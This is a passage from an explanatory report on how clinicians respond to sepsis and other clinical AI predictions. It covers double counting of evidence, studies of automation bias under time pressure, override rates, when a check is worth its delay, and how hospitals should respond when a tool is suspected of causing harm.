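In this invented example, 5% of similar patients have sepsis. The alert appears for 50% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 5. Lactate is normal in 40% of patients with sepsis and 80% of the others, a ratio of 0.5. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis:

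odds before either finding = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds after the alert = 0.053 × 5 = 0.263, a probability of 21%

odds after the normal lactate = 0.263 × 0.5 = 0.132, a probability of 12%

The last step assumes that a normal lactate is equally likely with or without an alert, both among patients who have sepsis and among those who don't. This can't be true if the model used the lactate to calculate the score. The table shows what might happen among 10,000 patients.

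| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Patients with an alert | 250 | 950 | 21% |
| Alert and normal lactate, if the model did not use lactate | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| Alert and normal lactate, if the model used lactate | 80 | 380 | 17% |

When the model uses lactate, a high lactate causes many of the false alerts, so fewer occur in patients whose lactate is normal. A patient who triggers an alert despite a normal lactate must have other signs worrying enough to outweigh it. The doctor who arrives at 12% has counted the lactate twice. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 15%, this mistake could delay antibiotics for a patient who needs them.

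Some tools show a predicted risk instead of an alert. If one shows a risk of 21% and its model has already weighed the lactate properly, the doctor should leave the figure at 21%.

Double counting can also make a doctor too confident. Suppose a doctor examines a patient, puts the chance of sepsis at 21% and orders antibiotics. The model uses the order as an input, so the score rises and triggers an alert. If the doctor treats the alert as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 5, the estimate rises to 57%, although nobody has learned anything more about the patient. This may have happened with the first Epic model, which used antibiotics as an input.

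A display should therefore state which data the score has used, including doctors' orders, and how old they are. It could read "Sepsis alert. Used: heart rate, temperature, blood count, antibiotic order at 14:05. Not used: lactate at 14:20." The doctor then knows that the lactate adds information to the score, whereas the antibiotic order is already counted in it. A model with dozens of inputs would need a shorter list, perhaps limited to recent results and orders.

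Even with this list, the doctor can't just multiply the ratios, because patients with low blood pressure often have a high lactate too. A model that uses blood pressure has therefore partly accounted for the lactate without receiving it. When the lactate result arrives, it is safer for the software to recalculate the score using a model trained on both measurements.

### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

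Researchers at Imperial College London tested whether doctors would notice dangerous treatment advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated sepsis patients. The room had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, then saw a recommendation and could change their doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

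Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the dose. The researchers thought the colleague would most likely have rejected the recommendation, but did not test this.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. The analysis covered the 19 physicians whose eye movements the equipment could follow. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The physicians did not clearly look more often at the explanations beside it, although the researchers say the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also did not look more often at the patient's chart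 or monitor. They seem to have recognized bad doses from their own knowledge, without investigating why the AI had suggested them.

The simulation probably makes dangerous advice look easier to catch than it is. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme. On average, the unsafe noradrenaline doses differed from the physicians' final choices by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe doses. Smaller errors would be harder to spot. The physicians also had no time limit, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients, which may have made them more careful.

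Designers often add explanations to help clinicians catch errors, but the results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI, and showing them image-based explanations as well made no significant difference to that loss.

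### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors can be misled even when they have experience or training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product's would be.

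In a newer randomized trial that Sánchez also describes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. Some of the physicians received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

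Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI when they haven't seen its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in randomly chosen consultations, and in the rest the software recorded them but hid them.

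Doctors named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see its suggestions and 39% of those where the suggestions were hidden. That difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

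The 39% of doctors who reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing it were probably misled by the symptoms. So when someone reviews an injury, a doctor's agreement with a wrong prediction doesn't prove that the prediction caused the mistake. If the difference between the groups is real, the formula for the probability of necessity implies that the display caused at least 30% of the matching mistakes in the group that saw it.

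### When outcomes contradict the prediction

A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction may still notice the mistake when outcomes contradict it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

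In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the other, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
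| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. When the drug worked, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little idea how such patients did without it. When the drug was useless, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and still thought it worked, even though those patients recovered as often as treated ones.

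Following the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it doesn't explain why the physicians misjudged how well the drug worked. Doctors on a real ward know much more about each patient, but they rarely see 60 similar cases in a row with an immediate result for each.

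Software could count the outcomes for them. In these experiments, a table of recoveries with and without the drug would have shown that the labels were meaningless. A real hospital would also need a comparison group, such as a holdout.

A single patient's outcome is much weaker evidence about the model. About one in eight patients with a predicted risk of 12% should have sepsis, so one such case doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. But a change in the patient's condition still matters for treatment. The man with early sepsis had a score of 12, and his nurse decided to wait. If his blood pressure then fell, the display could show "Score of 12 calculated at 20:00. Blood pressure has fallen since. Reassess now." The nurse would know not to rely on the old score before the software had calculated a new one.

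### Showing both sides

When the evidence conflicts, a tool can show several possible treatments and leave the choice to the doctor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. Their AI finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than the doctors' actual decisions, but not in some kinds of complex case.

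The experiment therefore used six complex cases, for which five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI.

| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
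|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47% | – |
| One recommendation | 56% | 32% |
| Options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| Options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

None of the three displays was significantly better or worse than no AI. Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did much better than the advice, partly because they adapted it. For example, they might give the suggested amount of fluid but change the plan for drugs that raise blood pressure. When the advice was poor, plans close to the recommendation were far more likely to be top-rated than plans further from it.

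The single recommendation also had a drawback. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4% of decisions, compared with 16% without AI. Some physicians given several options to consider were frustrated that the AI seemed equally confident in opposing treatments.

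This experiment gives little evidence that a list of treatments protects doctors from poor advice. But it did not test a display of the evidence for and against a single diagnosis, such as a fever for it and a normal lactate against it. It also measured agreement with specialists, not whether patients survived.

### Asking for one decisive measurement

A new measurement can settle a conflict that listing more options would not. Waiting for it is worthwhile only if the result could change the treatment. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose estimated risk of sepsis is above 15%, and an alert has raised a patient's estimated risk to 21%. The table compares two hypothetical tests.

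| | Likelihood ratio if positive | Likelihood ratio if negative | Risk if positive | Risk if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 4 | 0.2 | 51% | 5% |
| Test B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 28% | 17% |

Test B would leave the patient's risk above 15% whatever its result, so it would only delay treatment. Test A could change the decision, but the tool should recommend it only if the result will arrive before the delay can injure the patient.

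Clinicians can also use a treatment as a test. Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed six intensive care teams in addition to running the think-aloud study. In both settings, clinicians often chose a small trial treatment, such as a little fluid, to see how the patient responded. A clinician on one of the teams said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." One physician in the think-aloud study suggested 250 to 500 millilitres, far less than the 2.1 litres in the sepsis protocol described earlier. Even this smaller amount carries some risk for a patient with heart failure. Raising the patient's legs shifts blood towards the heart without adding fluid, although the doctors in the study warned that the results of such tests are open to interpretation.

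### Calling a second clinician

When no quick test can resolve the conflict, another clinician may help. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after seeing unsafe advice, and 36% after seeing safe advice. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked much more often than experienced ones (70% compared with 28%). The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help.

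A colleague can also persuade a physician to accept an unsafe recommendation. In one unsafe case per physician, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted a recommendation they had first rejected. The second clinician should therefore assess the patient before seeing the prediction, so that the two opinions are as independent as possible. This takes more time than a quick test, and at night it may take the only senior doctor away from another patient.

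### Withdrawing the prediction

The software should withdraw a prediction if it finds that the prediction used faulty data. It should not withdraw one just because a doctor disagrees, since doctors also reject safe advice. When models disagree, that is a warning, but it can't show which model is right.

Staff may already have acted on a score by the time a tool removes it from the screen. Suppose an alert at 14:10 used a lactate result from the wrong patient, and a doctor ordered fluid at 14:15. If the alert disappears at 14:40 without explanation, the fluid may keep running. The tool should notify everyone who saw the alert, with a message such as "Sepsis alert withdrawn: the lactate belonged to another patient. Fluid ordered at 14:15 is still running. Reassess." As with hidden predictions, the message should not suggest that the patient has no sepsis.

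Withdrawal would not help the woman with heart failure and a false alert, because her data are correct. A brief examination for signs of excess fluid would be a better start. If the findings were unclear, her doctor could call a senior colleague. In the meantime, the tool could show her heart failure diagnosis beside the alert.

### What an override can reveal

An override, in which a clinician rejects a tool's advice, is usually weak evidence that something is wrong with the tool. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and doctors stop safe and unsafe advice at the rates found in the Imperial College simulation.

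| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor stops it | 8 | 287 | 295 |
| Doctor allows it | 2 | 703 | 705 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 3% of the overrides concern unsafe advice. Doctors may override safe advice because they prefer another reasonable dose, distrust the tool or have made a mistake. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Advice that doctors do not override can still be unsafe, since in this example they allow two of the 10 unsafe recommendations.

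The overall override rate is not very sensitive either. If the share of unsafe advice rose from 1% to 10%, the override rate would rise only from about 30% to 34%. By the formula used earlier for trials, a hospital would need about 1,400 recommendations from before the rise in unsafe advice and 1,400 from after it to detect the difference reliably. At 10 a day, collecting the second set would take nearly five months. This is much faster than waiting for a difference in deaths, but the comparison works only if doctors' habits stay the same in the meantime. Sánchez proposes override rates as a possible safety indicator and says researchers still need to test them.

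Overrides are more useful when they cluster in one group of patients. If doctors reject 30% of all recommendations for fluid but 16 of 20 for patients on dialysis, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the hospital should check whether the model or the protocol takes dialysis into account. A short reason from the clinician makes these patterns easier to find. When Adam Hart refused to give fluid to the patient in Nevada, a reviewer would have learned much more from the words "dialysis catheter" than from a record that he had dismissed the alert.

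When doctors override a tool's advice, a reviewer should compare the rejected advice with the patient's record before developers retrain the model, ideally without knowing which treatment came from the doctor and which from the tool. A model retrained simply to avoid overrides would learn to recommend what doctors already do, including their mistakes, and would lose any advice that was better than usual practice.

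## How does time pressure change the response to a wrong prediction?

The doctors in the Imperial College simulation had no time limit, so they could compare a recommended dose with their own judgement before accepting it. In an emergency, staff may have only seconds. Experiments with timers suggest that people in a hurry rely more on a tool's advice. It is less clear whether clinicians in a hurry accept wrong advice more often, and very little of the evidence comes from clinicians treating real patients.

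### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to solve puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw this advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Under time pressure, an on-screen clock counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, although participants could overrun.

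The researchers measured overreliance, defined as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best. In their first experiment, 159 participants alternated between blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants who had worked with a timer kept hurrying in later blocks without one, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 participants timers either throughout or not at all.

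| Second experiment | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

This time, pressure clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. But the advice also helped more under pressure. Seeing it first raised the average score by 11 points without a timer and by 23 points with one. If clinicians behave the same way, a hospital that switched its tool off at busy times to prevent overreliance could lose more than it gained.

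Clinicians may well behave differently. The puzzles needed no prior knowledge, everything relevant was on the screen, and a mistake hurt nobody.

### Pathology experts with ten seconds

The best evidence from medical experts comes from an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real program that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

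Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. Time pressure made no difference to how often wrong advice appeared to overturn a correct judgement. In each condition, with and without the countdown, 19 of 280 estimates were cases in which an expert had been right alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice.

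The errors in these cases averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But individual errors varied by about 20 points, so with only 19 cases in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody repeated the task alone, so the study also can't rule out that some experts might have changed their minds without any advice.

There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Average reliance rose from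 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Greater reliance did not make the experts worse overall. With the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A third report, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), found that experts gave more weight to advice that matched their own mistaken estimates, though the effect seemed weaker under time pressure. Perhaps experts in a hurry follow advice more often whether or not it fits what they already think.

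### Clinicians in simulated emergencies

A countdown for each image is artificial, and the pathology researchers point out that real deadlines come from the number of samples waiting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on trauma care that is closer to an emergency. Thirty-five clinicians listened to reports about 12 injured children, based on real cases. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and to finish within 30 seconds of the end of the report.

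In some cases, a simulated AI summarized the findings as they came in and gave its recommendations at the end of the report. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with this help as without AI. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, but the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct recommendations and those made with incorrect ones.

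One likely reason is that the recommendations came late. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. The final answer was wrong in 34 of the other 71 decisions, but in 26 of those the clinician had chosen it before seeing the advice. In the remaining eight, two clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, and six gave their first answer after seeing it. The advice could therefore have caused at most eight new errors, although it may also have discouraged some clinicians from reconsidering the other 26 answers.

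Every clinician in this experiment had a time limit, so the effect of time pressure can't be measured. Even without AI, the effect of time pressure on clinicians varies. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73% of questions correctly without a time limit and 50% with one, or 57% after an adjustment for harder questions. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, time pressure did not change how likely emergency physicians were to identify the diagnosis the researchers were interested in.

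Of the experiments described here, only the one in pathology compared how medical experts handled wrong advice with and without time pressure, and it involved no emergency. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan a patient. We therefore don't know how often lack of time leads a doctor treating a patient with septic shock to follow a wrong prediction.

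### Advice first or judgement first?

Time pressure seems to strengthen anchoring, the influence of whatever a person sees or thinks first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, both with non-experts, that fit this pattern. When people saw a prediction first, those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. People who made their own decision first were more willing to change it after seeing the AI's advice if they had more time.

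A hospital that shows the prediction first therefore gets faster decisions, but its clinicians anchor more on the tool. In the second puzzle experiment, participants under time pressure took 14 seconds longer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, but their overreliance was 44% instead of 59%. Their average scores were about the same. In an exploratory analysis, people who tended to overrely on the AI did better on hard puzzles when they had to answer first (70% compared with 55%). The other participants gained little from answering first.

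Asking for a judgement first may also lead people to ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct decision in 487 of 569 cases where the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they followed it in only 139 of 1,384 cases. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people agreed with correct advice more often when they saw it alongside the task than when they saw it after their first decision. The difference was not significant for wrong advice.

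Whether clinicians should give their own judgment before seeing the prediction probably depends on the decision. A doctor choosing a dose of noradrenaline already has a patient in mind and can take a few seconds to enter a planned dose before the recommendation appears. A sepsis alert may reach a nurse who wasn't thinking about the patient. The alert could prompt the nurse to examine the patient now and show the suspected diagnosis only after the nurse gives a brief first impression, but this proposal would need testing. If staff must act within seconds, the tool should show its prediction immediately.

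### When is a check worth the delay?

A simple rule can help a hospital decide how much checking to require. A check is worth its delay if

p × q × H > c × t

where p is the chance that the prediction is wrong, q is the chance that the check catches the mistake, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. On the other side, c is the harm caused by each minute of delay and t is the number of minutes the check takes. The harms can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one. Here they are percentage points of added risk of death.

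Suppose, using invented values, that a sepsis alert has a 20% chance of being wrong and an examination would catch half of the mistakes. Acting on a wrong alert adds 10 percentage points to the patient's risk of death, and each minute of delay adds 0.05 points on average. The examination would therefore prevent an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 point of risk, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 1 / 0.05 = 20 minutes.

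| Situation | p | q | H | c | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 minutes |
| Same alert, but a hurried check catches fewer mistakes | 0.2 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 minutes |
| Same alert, but the first treatment is less risky | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 4 minutes |
| Alert that is usually false | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 80 minutes |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 6 seconds |

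In cardiac arrest, the heart has stopped pumping and the chance of survival falls quickly. If each minute of delay adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death, delaying treatment for a check is justified only if the check takes six seconds or less. That is long enough to see whether the patient responds, but not to wait for a blood result. Staff can avoid the delay by checking while they treat. For example, one nurse can start chest compressions while another looks for a loose monitor lead.

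The rule gives an upper limit, and a quicker check is usually better. For the sepsis alert, a three-minute examination that catches half of the mistakes has a net benefit of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 points. A laboratory test that catches 80% but takes 40 minutes has a net benefit of 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 points, so waiting for it would do more harm than good.

The rule also assumes that a check never leads staff to reject a correct prediction. Suppose the examination wrongly leads doctors not to treat 10% of patients whose alert is correct, and each mistake adds 10 points of risk. This adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points of risk on average, which reduces the benefit from 1 point to 0.2 and the acceptable delay from 20 minutes to four. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If stopping safe advice were always as harmful as following unsafe advice, a check with that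 error rate would do net harm even if it took no time. But in practice, a doctor who rejects a safe dose usually chooses another reasonable one.

A hospital should do this calculation in advance, not at the bedside, and could use it to decide what its protocol requires after each type of alert. It can estimate p from past alerts and t from the times in its records, but H and c will be rough guesses, so it should try a range of values for them. For individual patients, Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a tool could show how likely a pending result is to change its recommendation, how long the result will take and how the patient might change in the meantime. These quantities are similar to those in the rule. The researchers have not tested such a display.

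### How much work do alerts create?

So far, the rule counts only harm to the patient with the alert. But while a nurse checks the alert, she is unavailable to other patients, and c should include the harm to them too. In the 2026 validation of Epic's second sepsis model, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. If each check takes three minutes, each case takes 63 to 105 minutes of staff time to find. The alerts can therefore add to the time pressure staff are under when they judge them.

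*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that flags possible bleeding in the brain. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Strong and colleagues also found studies in which frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work.

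The survey suggests that too little trust can also be dangerous. Half of the radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it didn't. If they act on that distrust, the software will rarely help them catch a bleed they have missed. These are opinions, though, and radiologists may behave differently when an alert appears.

### Moving the checks away from the ward

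A remote nurse can screen alerts before they reach the ward. Suppose 30 alerts arrive in a shift and one is correct. If ward staff spend five minutes on each, they lose 150 minutes. If a remote nurse spends two minutes on each patient's record and passes on ten alerts, including the correct one, ward staff lose only 50 minutes.

Screening the 30 alerts takes the remote nurse 60 minutes, so the arrangement works only if they are spread out. If they all arrive within a few minutes, the last patient waits almost an hour. The nurse also can't examine anyone and may dismiss a correct alert because the record looks normal. Screening may not remove the false alerts either. Elven Mitchell estimated that about half of the alerts at his hospital in Modesto were false, even though it already has a central team. A hospital should measure how long remote screening takes and review a sample of the alerts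 it dismisses.

A rapid response team brings extra staff to the bedside, often with more experience of emergencies, and experience seems to reduce the effect of wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and to 20% among the least experienced. The more experienced participants in the pathology experiment also relied less on the AI.

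But a team can answer only one call at a time. If it gets 12 calls a day at random times and each takes half an hour, it is busy for a quarter of the day, so about one call in four has to wait. When the New Jersey hospitals connected the Deterioration Index to their teams, the share of stays that a team attended rose by about half. In the example, the same rise would mean 18 calls a day, and more than one in three would have to wait. The hospitals' lower death rate is encouraging, but their evaluation tested the alert and the automatic call together, so it can't show how much the team contributed.

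Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts about the same patient, but a fixed mute can hide an alert that staff need, as in the Boston simulation. If a patient develops sepsis just after a false alert, an eight-hour mute could delay treatment by nearly eight hours. At 0.05 points a minute, that delay adds about 24 points of risk, which far outweighs the burden of a 20-minute check. A safer design would end the mute as soon as the score rises clearly or an important new result arrives. For example, if a nurse dismisses an alert at a score of 26, the software could stay silent at 28 but alert again at 36. A hospital could compare such rules in silent mode before choosing one.

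### Starting with a step that staff can stop

Staff can sometimes treat and check at the same time, by starting with a small part of the treatment and examining the patient while it takes effect. For example, a doctor can order the small trial dose of fluid described earlier, 250 millilitres, for the woman with heart failure and listen to her lungs before deciding whether to continue. If she has sepsis, treatment has already started, and if she doesn't, she has received about an eighth of the protocol's volume.

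A small first dose reduces H, the harm from acting on a wrong prediction. It may also reduce c, the harm from each further minute of checking, because the patient has already had some treatment. How much either falls depends on the patient.

Many treatments can cause harm that doctors cannot reverse by stopping them once a prediction proves wrong. Doctors can stop antibiotics after the first dose if the patient turns out to have no infection. But a drug that dissolves clots can cause bleeding in the brain, and stopping the infusion does not undo the damage. An alert for a blocked artery should therefore prompt staff to call the stroke team and prepare the treatment room immediately, while a doctor checks the scan before anyone gives the drug.

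## What should happen once harm is suspected?

Hospitals usually have to respond to suspected harm long before they can prove it. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because nurses said there were too many, and the analysis that confirmed the surge came out 19 months later. But stopping a tool that was helping patients can also harm them, so the hospital has to weigh the two risks with little evidence about either.

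### What a hospital can do

The hospital should preserve the logs first, because some of the other responses destroy evidence. After a software update replaces the model, investigators may be unable to rerun the old version to see, for example, what it would have predicted with a correct lactate result. The hospital should therefore also ask for a working copy of the model, and save the alert threshold and treatment protocol in use at the time of the suspected harm.

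| Response | What it can achieve | How it can harm patients |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs and the model | Reviewers can reconstruct the case | Only if staff leave a faulty tool running to collect more data |
| Warn users | Staff check alerts more carefully | Staff may dismiss correct alerts |
| Raise the alert threshold | Fewer false alerts | More missed cases |
| Return to silent mode | Scores no longer affect care, but the software still records them | Staff lose the correct warnings |
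| Switch the tool off | Also ends any technical trouble the software causes | Staff lose the warnings, and the hospital loses the data |
| Retrain the model | May correct a fault in the model | The new version may learn from records that the old one altered |

Raising the alert threshold can cause more deaths than it prevents. In the first example in this report, alerts caught 30 of 50 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients and were false for 120 other patients. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 20 cases with 50 false alerts, avoiding 70 false alerts but losing 10 correct ones. If one correct alert in 20 prevents a death and one false alert in 200 causes one, the change would prevent 0.35 deaths and cause 0.5. If one false alert in 100 causes a death, the change would prevent 0.7 deaths and still cause 0.5, so it would be worthwhile. If the suspected harm is that low scores delay treatment,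 raising the threshold would make that harm worse.

A narrower response is often better. If the hospital suspects that patients with heart failure are getting too much fluid after false alerts, it can change the protocol for those patients the same day and leave the alerts on for everyone.

Retraining should come last. It takes time, the new version needs its own silent test, and it can't correct a dangerous protocol.

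### Losing a tool that staff depend on

Withdrawing an alert may leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never introduced it. Suppose nurses used to check every patient every four hours. After several years with a deterioration score, they check low-score patients every eight hours and rely on the alert to flag the rest. If the hospital withdraws the alert overnight, nurses do not automatically return to four-hour checks. With invented numbers, the death rate might be 12% before the tool, 10% with it and 13% after its withdrawal. None of the trials described earlier withdrew an alert from staff who had used it for years, so the size of this effect is unknown.

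A hospital can write down in advance what it will do if it has to switch the model off. It could return to more frequent rounds for the first few days, or use a simple rule like the one in the Saudi Arabian trial. It should also put a notice where the score used to appear, such as "Sepsis alerts are off. No alert does not mean low risk."

### How strong must the evidence be?

A hospital shouldn't wait until it is certain. Suppose a harmful tool would add h deaths per 100 flagged patients, and a tool that works would prevent b deaths per 100. If the probability that the tool is harmful is π, then silencing it saves lives on average when

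π × h > (1 − π) × b, or equivalently π > b / (b + h)

If h is 2 and b is 1, the hospital should silence the tool once the probability of harm exceeds one in three. For a tool with strong evidence of benefit, b might be 4, and the probability would have to exceed two in three. If nobody has shown that the tool prevents deaths, b may be close to zero, and a modest suspicion of harm is enough to justify silencing it.

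A hospital can combine an alarm from a cumulative-sum chart with its earlier estimate of the probability that the tool is harmful. The chart in the earlier example would detect a lasting rise in deaths after about five months and give a false alarm every six or seven years. In any five months, the chance of an alarm is therefore roughly 50% if the tool is harmful and 6% if it is not. A hospital that had put the probability of harm at 10% should raise it to about 48% after an alarm. With h at 2 and b at 1, that is high enough to justify silencing the tool, even though the tool is still slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

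When the probability of harm is close to the dividing line, the hospital can hide the alerts for a random half of patients. This halves the number of patients exposed to possible harm and starts a comparison that could show whether the alerts are harmful. If the hospital already had strong reason to think the alerts were dangerous, it would be wrong to keep showing them for the other half.

### Who should be able to stop a tool at night?

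Some failures are obvious without statistics. A laboratory feed may change its units so that the kidney model flags nearly every patient, or a score may use another patient's results. These failures can happen at night, when the committee that approved the tool is unavailable.

Turning the tool off until morning does little harm on average if the suspicion proves wrong. A tool that flags 10 patients a day will flag about four in ten hours. If its alerts save one flagged patient in 50, turning it off for those ten hours loses an average of 0.08 lives, or one death for every 12 unnecessary stops. That risk is low enough to let one person decide to turn the tool off, but too high for staff to silence alerts because they are annoying.

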